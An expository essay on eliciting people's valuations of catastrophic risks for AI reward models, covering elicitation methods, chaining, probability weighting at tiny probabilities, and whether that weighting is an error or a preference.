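*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) cites evidence that people answer more consistently when they make a series of choices than when an interviewer asks them directly for their point of indifference.

A price list shows all the choices at once. Each row offers a choice between the ten-day power cut and a different chance of the pandemic, and the respondent marks the row where they switch. For a catastrophe, the chances have to fall by a constant factor from row to row, or the list will never reach the small ones. A list from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million in factors of ten has seven rows. If the respondent refuses 1 in 10,000 but accepts 1 in 100,000, the ratio is between 10,000 and 100,000. Narrowing that range to a factor of about 1.5 takes more than thirty rows.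 A respondent with no firm view may also just pick a row near the middle.

Bisection reaches the same precision with five questions. The interviewer starts halfway along the range on a logarithmic scale, at 1 in 10,000. If the respondent refuses, the next question is halfway along what remains, at about 1 in 316,000, and so on. But one wrong answer sends all the later questions into the wrong part of the range, and the interviewer never finds out. A respondent who answers wrongly one time in ten has only a 59 per cent chance of answering all five correctly.

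The 1991 survey let people express doubt. Respondents ticked the chances of success at which they would definitely have the treatment, crossed those at which they would definitely refuse it, and put an asterisk by the one they found hardest to decide on. This seems a better format for catastrophes than asking for a single number. If someone would certainly accept a 1 in a million risk, would certainly refuse a 1 in 1,000 risk and can't decide in between, their severity ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and a reward model should represent that uncertainty.

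Like bisection, adaptive methods choose each question based on earlier answers, but they also allow for mistakes. A computer assigns a probability to every candidate severity ratio, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer, and selects the next question expected to reduce uncertainty about the ratio most. Suppose the ratio could be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000, all equally likely at first, and respondents answer in line with their true ratio nine times in ten. The computer asks whether the respondent would accept a 1 in 30,000 chance of the pandemic to avoid the power cut. Only someone with a ratio of 100,000 should refuse. If the respondent refuses, the probability of 100,000 rises to 82 per cent and the other two fall to 9 per cent each.

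Bisection would stop there, but the adaptive method looks for the most informative question to ask next. If all questions have the same error rate, that is the question whose answer is hardest to predict. There is a 25 per cent chance that the respondent would accept 1 in 30,000 if asked again, and a 17 per cent chance that they would accept 1 in 3,000. The computer therefore repeats the 1 in 30,000 question, perhaps in different words. Another refusal raises the probability that the ratio is 100,000 to 98 per cent. An acceptance cancels the earlier refusal and makes all three ratios equally likely again.

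Adaptive questioning saves time and catches random slips, but if the computer's model wrongly assumes expected utility, more questions only narrow its estimate around the wrong ratio. The computer can estimate probability weighting along with severity if it asks several kinds of question. Standard gambles between one power cut and one pandemic can't separate the two, however the computer selects them.

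### How the methods disagree

The choice of elicitation method matters if an AI system is meant to reflect its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that some methods are much more reliable and valid than others.

A certainty equivalent and a standard gamble should give consistent answers. If a respondent finds a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic exactly as bad as a ten-day power cut, and an interviewer later asks what chance of the pandemic is as bad as a ten-day power cut, the answer should be 1 in 10,000. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people linked questions in both orders, for gains and for losses. The answers disagreed seriously in all four experiments.

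Probability weighting can't explain this, because both questions involve the same lottery, and whatever weight a person gives to the probability should affect both answers alike. Random error can produce a bias, but not the pattern that Hershey and Schoemaker found. They attribute it to a shift in the reference point. In a standard gamble, the sure outcome stays the same from question to question, and people come to think of it as something they already have. Loss aversion then makes the lottery less attractive, so a respondent who has accepted the power cut insists on a lower chance of the pandemic and appears to consider the pandemic worse than they actually do. Correcting only for probability weighting would not remove this error.

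McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, examined a different inconsistency, in which the utilities derived from a person's certainty equivalents depend on which probability the interviewer fixes. They linked this to the special appeal of certainty and proposed comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead, which their experiments supported. They also objected to procedures that use one answer to set the next question, because any bias carries over and can grow.

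Bleichrodt and colleagues tested five methods on the same 65 economics students at the University of Murcia. The students came to five one-hour sessions, at least a week apart, and used one method in each. They judged two states of poor health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years, with death as the worst outcome. The table gives the results for 24 years in the milder state, which involved moderate pain, moderate anxiety and some trouble with walking and washing. Utility runs from 0 for death to 1 for 24 years of full health. The last two columns follow from the median answers, assuming every year of life counts equally.

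| Method | What the student had to supply | Median answer | Utility of the health state | How many times worse death is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The chance of full health, with death otherwise, that matches 24 years in the health state | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Certainty equivalent | The years in the health state that match that same lottery | 27 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Value equivalent | The years of full health in the lottery that make it match 24 years in the health state | 28 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
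| Lottery equivalent, varying a probability | The chance of full health that matches a 35% chance of the health state | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| Lottery equivalent, varying an outcome | The years of full health, at a 35% chance, that match a 35% chance of the health state | 11 | 0.46 | 1.8 |

All three methods with a sure outcome made death look worse than the two lottery equivalents did. Under expected utility with every year valued equally, the two lottery equivalents did not differ significantly for either health state at any duration.

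One explanation is that people depart from expected utility mainly when an option is certain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility predicts choices well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40 per cent of subjects. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the probability weights cancel when both lotteries have a 35 per cent chance of the better outcome. The trade-off method for correcting individual answers also relies on this cancellation. The weights don't cancel when the student varies the probability, so the two lottery equivalents could agree only if the students overweighted probabilities only a little between 10 and 20 per cent, where the answers mostly fell.

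Catastrophes are a harder case on both counts. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic leaves the status quo 99.99 per cent certain, so two such lotteries are both very close to certainty, whereas the students' lottery equivalents involved chances of death of 65 per cent or more. If Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses held at tiny probabilities, a respondent who found a 1 in 20,000 chance of the pandemic as bad as an even chance of the power cut would have a severity ratio of about 420, not 10,000. Even the agreement in the students' answers was fragile, because the two lottery equivalents differed significantly in every comparison once Bleichrodt and colleagues let the value of extra years diminish under expected utility.

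The study is also an early test of population-average correction. It made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across two health states and three durations. Under expected utility, 44 of the comparisons showed a significant difference. Correcting everyone's answers with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameters reduced that number to 33. Using parameters fitted to each student reduced it to 15, but this correction had an advantage because Bleichrodt and colleagues chose the parameters to bring the methods as close together as possible.

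Bleichrodt and colleagues judge that the 1992 medians worked well for the methods with a sure outcome, but the medians overcorrected the lottery equivalent that varied a probability. They lower the standard gamble's utility, calculated from the median answers in the table, from 0.68 to 0.40 and raise the lottery equivalent's from 0.49 to 0.70, so the gap between the two methods reverses and widens. Anyone using average parameters therefore has to check them against the question format as well as the population.

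### Chaining small harms to large ones

In chaining, the interviewer asks people to value a moderate harm in money, links that harm to death with a standard gamble, and multiplies the results. This avoids asking people to trade money directly against a tiny risk of death. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, used chaining to value road safety in Britain, hoping that smaller steps would reduce the serious biases found with direct questions. In a 1982 survey, for example, leaving aside people who would pay nothing, more than a third offered the same sum for two different reductions in their risk of death.

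Members of the research team interviewed 167 people in 1997. The moderate harm was a road injury that meant two weeks in hospital and a full recovery after 18 months. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe the steps:

1. Respondents stated the most they would pay for a certain cure and the least they would accept as compensation for certainly suffering the injury. The averages were £5,258 and £33,746. The rate at which a person trades money against a small risk of the injury lies between the two sums. For someone who gave the average answers, it comes to about twice the smaller one, or £10,516.
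2. Respondents then imagined an accident that would kill them without treatment. Treatment A had a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and otherwise left them with the injury. Treatment B had a higher risk p and otherwise restored them to health within days. To find p, they sorted cards showing different risks into piles for "would choose B", "would not" and "unsure", and then looked more closely at the unsure pile. The average p was 41 in 1,000, which makes death (1 − 0.001)/(0.041 − 0.001), or about 25, times as bad as the injury.
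3. Multiplying £10,516 by 25 gives a value of about £263,000 for preventing one death.

Both options in the middle step's gamble carry a background risk, which may have made people more willing to accept extra risk. In 1997, only 16 of the 167 respondents (about 10 per cent) refused any extra risk, compared with 75 per cent for nearly the same injury in 1991. But the 1997 respondents also had to imagine that they would die without treatment, so the background risk may not explain the whole difference.

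Multiplying averages is misleading, because people who value the injury highly may also accept the least risk of death. The researchers therefore multiplied each respondent's figures before averaging. With a logarithmic utility function for wealth, the mean was £2.98 million and the median £460,000. Two respondents accounted for more than half of the total, and without them the mean fell to £1.26 million. After considering the trimmed means and the medians, the government chose a figure of about £1 million.

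Jones-Lee and Spackman justify using expected utility in the middle step by noting that both treatments were risky, and they cite the five-method study in support. But that evidence comes from a different part of the probability scale. The study's lottery equivalents used chances of 10 to 35 per cent for the better outcome, while the median respondent in 1997 stopped at a 12 in 1,000 risk of death.

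The researchers included a consistency check using a milder injury that took three or four months to heal. Respondents put a money value on the milder injury, then answered a gamble that linked it to the 18-month injury, which the existing gamble linked to death. This longer chain should have given the same value for preventing a death as the shorter one. Instead, the mean value was about eight times as high before the researchers removed extreme answers and 60 to 70 per cent higher afterwards, and the median was about double.

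In *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions*, Thomas and Vaughan (2015) consider the method refuted. The survey data allow two estimates of how each person trades money against the risk of the 18-month injury, one from their direct answers about that injury and one by way of the milder injury. These estimates should match, but they are very different and barely correlated. Thomas and Vaughan also object that the utility functions imply that the respondents have absurdly little wealth, and that the same people have different amounts depending on the injury.

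Several of the original researchers defended their work in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of a prevented fatality"'* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2015). Thomas and Vaughan quote them as conceding "a definite and seemingly systematic divergence" between the direct and indirect estimates. Jones-Lee and Loomes then wrote a further reply about which utility function suits people who would pay at least as much to avoid an injury as they would accept for suffering it, and whether anyone can legitimately infer a person's wealth from such answers. By Thomas and Vaughan's account, this reply did not address the divergence.

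The defenders may well be right about wealth, since nobody had asked the respondents to reveal it. The critics have the better case on the main point, because two estimates of the same quantity can't both be good measures of it if they barely correlate. Jones-Lee and Spackman respond that the extra link probably compounded the errors and that the shorter chain is more reliable. That is plausible, but it would make estimates for catastrophes less reliable, because they need longer chains.

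Suppose an interviewer connects the power cut to the pandemic through three intermediate disasters, each ten times as bad as the last, giving four links and a total ratio of 10,000. If every link is 50 per cent too high, the final ratio is about five times its true value. If each link is instead equally likely to be double or half its true value, the errors tend to cancel, and the median respondent's ratio is correct. But the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so over four links the mean ratio is 2.4 times the true value, and one respondent in 16 has a ratio 16 times the true value. The British answers were skewed in the same way, with a few enormous values pulling the mean far above the median.

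Chaining keeps each probability in the range where researchers have measured the weighting function, so the answers can be corrected with measured weights. In the four-link chain, each gamble has an indifference point of about 10 per cent. With Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses, and the status quo as the reference point, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 17 per cent. Correcting for this reduces each apparent ratio of 10 to 5.9, and the apparent 10,000 for the whole chain to about 1,200. If the same curve held for very small probabilities, this respondent would be indifferent in a direct standard gamble at a risk of about 1 in 29,000, which implies an apparent ratio of 29,000. Correcting that ratio would mean extending the curve far below 5 per cent, where Tversky and Kahneman themselves did not trust it.

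## How people weight probabilities below one per cent

Correcting an indifference risk of 1 in 10,000 for probability weighting requires a value for w(1/10,000), but most experiments test only much higher probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) based their curve for losses on 28 lotteries. The lowest chance of the larger loss was 1 per cent, which only two of the lotteries used. The median student found a 1 per cent chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. With the exponent of 0.88 for diminishing sensitivity, the first answer implies a weight of 0.025 for a 1 per cent chance, and the second implies 0.052. The fitted curve passes between them at 0.040.

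### Measuring the weights one at a time

A formula fitted to moderate probabilities also assigns weights to tiny ones, even if no one has observed choices at those probabilities. Hajimoladarvish (2017), in *Very Low Probabilities in the Loss Domain*, measured each weight separately, without assuming a formula for weighting or utility.

The experiment had two parts. In the first, participants chose one lottery from each of 35 pairs, which a computer displayed as pie charts. In an example from the instructions, one lottery had a 33 per cent chance of losing £60 and a 67 per cent chance of winning £350, and the other had the same chances of losing £1,030 and winning £1,100. The method varies the larger loss until the participant finds the two lotteries about equally good, then replaces the smaller loss with that amount and repeats the search. Because the probabilities stay the same, their weights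 do too, and each new loss is worse than the last by the same amount of utility.

In the second part, participants chose between a sure loss and a lottery over a smaller and a larger loss. If someone is indifferent between the sure loss and the lottery, and the sure loss lies 3 per cent of the way from the smaller loss to the larger one on their utility scale, the probability of the larger loss has a weight of 0.03. The instructions gave an example with a probability of 1 in 100,000, in which one play in 100,000 ends in a loss of £60 and all the others in a loss of £333. The rare outcome in that example is the smaller loss, whereas in a catastrophe it is the larger one.

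All the losses were hypothetical. Hajimoladarvish considered it unethical to take participants' money, and people given money at the start of an experiment may gamble with it more freely than with their own. The amounts came from penalties, with £60 as the minimum for running a red light and £5,000 as the highest fine.

Participants faced small losses, large losses and a mixture of the two. They significantly overweighted most of the probabilities. With small losses, the weights formed the usual inverse-S curve, which lies above the line w(p) = p for small probabilities and below it for large ones. But more than half of participants underweighted a 10 per cent chance when the losses were small, and more than half underweighted a 1 per cent chance when small and large losses were mixed. Neither result fits the standard curves, which lie above the line at both probabilities.

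The overweighting of the smallest chances may partly reflect how people think about money. The expected loss from a 1 in 100,000 chance of a £5,000 fine is 5 pence. If value is roughly proportional to money, someone who would give up £1 to avoid that chance is overweighting it twentyfold. They may have chosen £1 because they consider it the smallest sum worth thinking about.

### Ignored or overweighted

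Kahneman and Tversky expected people to behave erratically when probabilities are near zero. They wrote in 1979 that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and they drew their weighting curve with gaps at both ends. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) explain in *Probability Weighting Functions* that in the 1979 theory, people simplify a lottery before evaluating it and may discard an extremely unlikely outcome at that stage. The 1992 version omits this stage because its rank-dependent weights require a continuous curve.

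Most economists have since concentrated on overweighting. Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, calls it the dominant view and gives the example that people typically prefer to pay $5 rather than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. With an exponent of 0.88, this preference implies that w(1/1,000) is above 0.0023, more than double the actual probability. It sets no upper limit on the weight. Overweighting would also explain why many people choose home insurance with a low deductible, the part of a claim they must pay themselves, but Barberis points out that people often overestimate the chances of rare events, which would lead to the same choice. An interviewer who states the probability largely avoids this ambiguity.

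Much of the evidence that people ignore small chances also comes from insurance. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. In experiments described by al-Nowaihi and Dhami, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues made the loss larger as its probability fell, so that the expected loss stayed the same. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought insurance, even at a subsidised premium.

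The 1977 paper offers two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or their sensitivity to losses may diminish, so that a loss a hundred times larger feels less than a hundred times as bad. In that case, they could turn down the insurance without neglecting the probability. The same ambiguity between weight and severity affects the indifference risk.

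The amounts people will pay for insurance are more revealing, because someone who merely finds large losses less than proportionally bad would still pay something. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people how much they would pay to insure against unlikely losses. People split into two groups, those who would pay nothing and those who would pay much more than the expected loss.

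*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found the same split in an experiment with large sums of money and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. This happened both when participants knew the exact probability and when it was ambiguous, although fewer people paid nothing when it was ambiguous, and the others paid more. Many participants who knew the exact probability still paid nothing, which weakens the suggestion by Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) in *Neglecting Disaster* that people don't insure against rare disasters because finding out the true probability takes effort.

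Behaviour on the roads is weaker evidence. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite Avner Bar-Ilan's calculation, from Israeli data, that a driver saves at most a minute by running a red light. For so small a saving of time, the risk of a fatal injury alone should deter anyone who considers death worse than losing 69.4 days. These figures imply that running a red light carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami infer that drivers who do it ignore this risk or give it far too little weight. But some drivers may not know the risk, and others may think they are too skilful for it to apply to them.

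Ignoring a probability affects the severity ratio differently from overweighting it. Suppose a respondent treats every chance below 1 in 1,000 as zero and takes larger chances at face value. To avoid a ten-day power cut, they will accept any risk of the pandemic smaller than 1 in 1,000, whether they find the pandemic 10,000 or 10 million times as bad as the power cut. Their indifference risk therefore shows only that the ratio is at least 1,000. Interviewers can look for such thresholds by replacing the ten-day power cut with a one-day cut. A respondent who compares the outcomes should now accept less risk, but one who applies a threshold will give the same answer as before.

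### Extending the curves towards zero

Both of the usual curves overweight small probabilities, and the ratio w(p)/p grows without limit as p approaches zero. With α at 0.65, Prelec's formula gives a one-in-a-million chance about 4,000 times its weight under expected utility. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (2009), al-Nowaihi and Dhami show that people with such curves would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even if the premium were unfair and buying the policy had a fixed cost. That conflicts with evidence that some people ignore such losses.

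Rablen (2023) explains in *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function* that the common formulas allow only two patterns near zero, whatever their parameters. Either the curve starts out vertical, so that people greatly overweight tiny chances, or it starts out flat, so that they give them almost no weight. Prelec's formula is flat at zero only if α is above 1, but then it also underweights moderately small probabilities and overweights large ones, the opposite of what most experiments find.

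Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's solution is to join pieces of several Prelec curves. The middle piece has the usual shape, with α below 1. Below some small probability, their composite function switches to

w(p) = exp(−β₀(−ln p)^α₀), with α₀ above 1,

where β₀ makes the two pieces meet. A third piece, which doesn't matter here, covers probabilities close to 1. The weight of a tiny chance now falls towards zero much faster than the chance itself.

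The table compares this function with the two usual ones. For the composite function, the pieces meet at 1 per cent, α₀ is 2 and β₀ is 0.127. These values are illustrative and not fitted to data.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.69 | Prelec, α = 0.65 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.454 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.170 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
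| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 0.030 | 0.0023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0145 | 0.000021 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000072 | 0.0040 | about 3 in 100 billion |

At probabilities of 1 in 10 and above, the three columns are so close that an experiment would need very precise data to distinguish them. At one in a million, Prelec's weight is about 56 times Tversky and Kahneman's, and the composite weight is far below both.

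For a respondent who stops at 1 in 10,000, expected utility gives a severity ratio of 10,000. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's curve lowers it to about 580, and Prelec's lowers it to 69. The composite function raises it to about 49,000, because it gives the risk less weight than its probability. Data from the usual range therefore don't even show whether the correction should raise or lower the ratio.

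Tversky and Kahneman's curve and Prelec's differ in how quickly the weight falls as the probability shrinks. Near zero, Tversky and Kahneman's weight is close to p^0.69, so it falls by a factor of 4.9 every time the probability falls by a factor of ten. Prelec's weight falls by a smaller factor each time, from 2.7 between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 to 1.9 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Prelec considers this an advantage, because it captures the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk raises its weight by 61 per cent on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and by 20 per cent on Prelec's.

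Prelec's curve at one in a million follows from his conditions on preferences, not from choices anyone made at that probability. Another condition in the same paper makes every prize depend on one further event, such as a coin toss, instead of several successes in a row, and requires the usual departures from expected utility to persist. This condition leads to a different formula, in which the weight can level off at a positive value as the probability approaches zero.

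A minimum weight of this kind would explain why some people refuse every risk. If the smallest weight a respondent can give to a possible pandemic is 0.01, they will refuse any chance of it once they find it more than 100 times as bad as the power cut. An interviewer might conclude that they consider the pandemic infinitely bad, when they could consider it only 200 times as bad as the power cut. Some of the people who accepted no added risk of death in the 1991 survey of road injuries may have been answering this way.

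Even if Prelec's formula is right, small errors in α matter far more at low probabilities. Changing α from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers the weight of a 10 per cent chance only from 0.19 to 0.17, but it lowers the weight of a one-in-a-million chance by more than a factor of four, from 0.0080 to 0.0019.

Stott (2006) compared 256 versions of prospect theory on experimental data, and the best one used Prelec's weighting function. This is a good reason to prefer Prelec's function for probabilities like those in the data. At much lower probabilities, a function that fits the data slightly better could still be much less accurate.

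Some experiments don't find an inverse-S curve. Rablen lists several in which the median curve is convex, starting flat and growing steeper, and cites one in which 83 of 124 people had such a curve. Rablen applies w to the chances of the better outcomes, so a convex curve, which lies below the line w(p) = p, gives too little weight to a small chance of winning and too much to a small chance of the worst outcome. The worst outcome's weight is 1 − w(1 − p). If w(p) = p², for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic gets a weight of about 2 in 10,000. The corrected severity ratio for a respondent who stops there is 5,000, and both of the usual curves would correct their answer far too much.

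### When more is at stake

All of these corrections assume that a probability has the same weight whatever the outcome. Researchers usually measure weights in the laboratory with modest sums of money, so this assumption has to hold for outcomes ranging from a $400 loss to a pandemic that kills everyone.

In *Is Probability Weighting Sensitive to the Magnitude of Consequences?*, Etchart-Vincent (2004) tested whether the size of a loss affects how people weight its probability, using larger and more realistic losses than the small sums in earlier experiments. The weighting curves had the usual inverse-S shape, but at small probabilities people were more pessimistic about larger losses. If this trend continues up to catastrophes, people overweight a small chance of catastrophe more than the same chance of losing money. Weights measured with money would then correct too little for this overweighting,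 leaving the severity ratio too high.

In Tversky and Kahneman's two lotteries with a 1 per cent chance of loss, the larger loss also got more weight, with the $400 loss getting about twice the weight of the $200 loss. In the corresponding lotteries for gains, the larger prize got less weight, since the median student valued a 1 per cent chance of winning $200 at $10 and a 1 per cent chance of winning $400 at only $12. With 25 students and so few lotteries, both differences could be due to chance. Across the whole study, doubling the sums in a lottery roughly doubled its certainty equivalent, as would be expected if the weights did not depend on the size of the sums.

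The gap between the losses in a lottery may affect probability weights more than the size of the losses does. In a later study, *Probability weighting and the 'level' and 'spacing' of outcomes* (2009), Etchart-Vincent compared lotteries over small losses, lotteries over large losses and lotteries that mixed the two. At moderate and high probabilities, both size and gap changed the weights, but the gap had a stronger effect, in the opposite direction. The lowest probability in that study was 1 per cent. Hajimoladarvish tested lower probabilities and found a significant effect of the gap but not of size.

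In a choice about a catastrophe, the loss is very large and so is the distance between the outcomes, since the alternative to the pandemic is ordinary life or a power cut. If the effects of loss size and distance both extend to tiny probabilities, they work against each other, and the effect of distance may be stronger. Hajimoladarvish's mixed lotteries, in which most people underweighted a 1 per cent chance, are a little closer to such a choice than lotteries over similar losses. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to assume that larger stakes always make people overweight catastrophic risks more.

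Future studies of stakes should also present small and large sums to different people, as Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009) did in *Incentive Effects on Risk Attitude in Small Probability Prospects*. They point out that most studies use the same people for both, so earlier choices may influence later ones.

Interviewers can partly avoid the problem by using the catastrophe itself to measure weights. They ask a respondent how long a power cut would have to last to be as bad as a 1 in 1,000 risk of the pandemic, and then as bad as a 1 in 10,000 risk. If they know how many times worse the respondent finds the longer power cut than the shorter one, that ratio equals w(1/1,000) divided by w(1/10,000), because the severity of the pandemic cancels. The ratio should be 10 under expected utility, about 4.9 on Tversky and Kahneman's curve and about 2.1 on Prelec's. This method measures how fast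 the weights fall, at the right stakes and close to the right probabilities, but it can't measure how large they are, because doubling every weight and halving the severity of the pandemic would leave both answers unchanged.

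## Whether probability weighting is an error or a preference

Removing probability weighting brings an AI system closer to what the respondent wants if the weighting is a mistake, but overrides the respondent if the weighting is part of how they want risks handled.

The two readings can lead to opposite actions. Take again a respondent who stops at 1 in 10,000, and a system that can remove a 1 per cent chance of the power cut by adding a one-in-a-million chance of the pandemic. Suppose the respondent's weights follow Prelec's curve with α at 0.65, which makes the severity ratio 69. If the weighting is an error, the system should combine this ratio with unweighted probabilities. The trade removes 0.01 units of expected loss and adds only 0.00007, so the system should make it. If the weighting is a preference, the system should weight the probabilities as the respondent does. The chance of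 a power cut then counts as 0.067 and the chance of the pandemic as 69 × 0.0040, or 0.28, so the system should refuse the trade.

### Expected utility as the standard

Many decision theorists think that expected utility is the right standard for good decisions, even though people's choices often violate it. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky agreed, writing in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker showed how to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from people's answers, leaving what Wakker calls "true tastes". On this view, an adviser uses prospect theory to understand how people answer and expected utility to decide what to do with the answers.

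The main argument for the standard is an argument for independence. Only one outcome of a lottery will happen, so the outcomes cannot make each other more valuable, as bread and butter do when eaten together. A person who ends up with a power cut gains or loses nothing from the outcomes that did not happen, so those outcomes should not change how bad the power cut is.

Weighting also makes the badness of a set of risks depend on how someone groups them. On Prelec's curve, a 1 in 10,000 chance has a weight of 0.0145, so ten decisions that each carry this risk have a total weight of 0.145. Their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000, which has a weight of only 0.030. Whether an AI system makes ten small decisions or one large one may depend only on how an engineer divided up the task, and that seems a poor reason for it to become about five times as cautious.

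### Weighting as an attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects this standard in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which, as Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, explains, is a rival account of ideal rationality and not a description of how people choose. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The lottery's value is

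u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, and each possible improvement on it is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the risk function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the person gives less weight to possible improvements and so more to the worst outcome. The formula is close to that of the 1992 version of prospect theory, but it has no reference point, and Buchak considers r a legitimate part of what the person wants. People can agree about how good each outcome is and still differ in how readily they risk something worse for a chance of something better. Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as sufficient for rational preference, as Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, but denies that it is the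 only rational option.

The formula can account for the pattern of choices in Allais's problems. Suppose utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p^1.25. The certain $2,400 is worth 2,400. The alternative offers a 99 per cent chance of at least $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of a further $100, so it is worth 0.9875 × 2,400 + 0.250 × 100, or about 2,395. The person therefore takes the sure money. In the second problem, a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 is worth 623 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 is worth 625, so the same person chooses the larger prize.

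As with Rablen's convex curves, a chance p of the pandemic gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − p). With this risk function, a 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of 1.25 in 10,000, and the severity ratio is 8,000 instead of 10,000. An attitude to risk can therefore explain the choices in Allais's problems while inflating a tiny risk by only a quarter, whereas Prelec's curve multiplies the 1 in 10,000 chance by 145. Buchak's theory permits a risk function that steep, but anyone defending it would have to say why a person should treat a 1 in 10,000 risk as if it were 1 in 69.

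Someone who accepts independence can ignore whatever two options have in common, which makes large decisions manageable. The main objection to Buchak's theory, which Briggs has made, is that people who follow it give up independence and so cannot simplify decisions this way. Buchak replies that this is a real disadvantage of her theory but does not show that these people are irrational.

Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory applies only when the description of each outcome includes everything the person cares about, and that it then does not easily explain the usual answers to Allais's problems. A sure $2,400 is not a sure outcome, because the rest of the winner's life remains uncertain. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offered two answers, but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both. In elicitation, a ten-day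 power cut is not a sure outcome either, because someone who accepts it still faces every other risk in their life, including other pandemics. An AI system that applied a respondent's risk function would have to apply it to all these risks together. That would settle the grouping problem in principle, but an interviewer cannot describe a respondent's entire future.

### Whether there is an undistorted preference

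Correcting a distorted answer means assuming that the respondent has a definite preference behind it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt this. They call the attempt to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly "preference purification". In their view, it implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent and an outer psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants. Economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted and never describe its psychology. If no such agent exists, a corrected severity ratio is just the formula's output and doesn't correspond to any fact about the respondent.

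The five-method study of health states lends some support to this worry, since the same students' answers varied so much with the question. Someone who believes that people have true preferences will look for the least biased method, while a sceptic will say that the students had no settled view and formed one in response to each question.

Supporters of purification usually deny that they need to assume an inner agent. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences are consistent with each other. Purified preferences can then be ones that are consistent, even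 if none of the person's mental processes would have produced them.

This reply removes the inner agent, but a respondent with inconsistent answers could become consistent by changing any of them, and the requirement of consistency does not determine which one to change. Infante and colleagues would rather have policies help people choose than satisfy purified preferences. An AI system could follow that advice by asking its user before a rare, major decision, but it could not ask about thousands of tiny risks a day.

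### Complexity and confusion

Evidence about what causes probability weighting can help decide between these views. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect calculation would choose differently. A mental shortcut can be sensible for someone who wants to save effort and still be improvable. An AI system that can calculate precisely has no reason to copy such a shortcut.

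Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber trace part of the weighting to cognitive uncertainty, which *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) defines as people's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. In their 2023 experiments, each lottery had a single gain or loss of fixed size, and only its probability varied. People who were less sure of their decisions responded less to changes in probability. A natural explanation is that unsure people stay close to some intermediate default. As an illustration, if someone gives nine tenths of the weight to the stated probability and one tenth to a default of 50 per cent, a 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of about 0.05. This person refuses any risk of an outcome more than 20 times as bad as the sure loss. If cognitive uncertainty is the cause, the refusal reflects difficulty in deciding,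 and a system should not treat it as a considered judgement about the pandemic.

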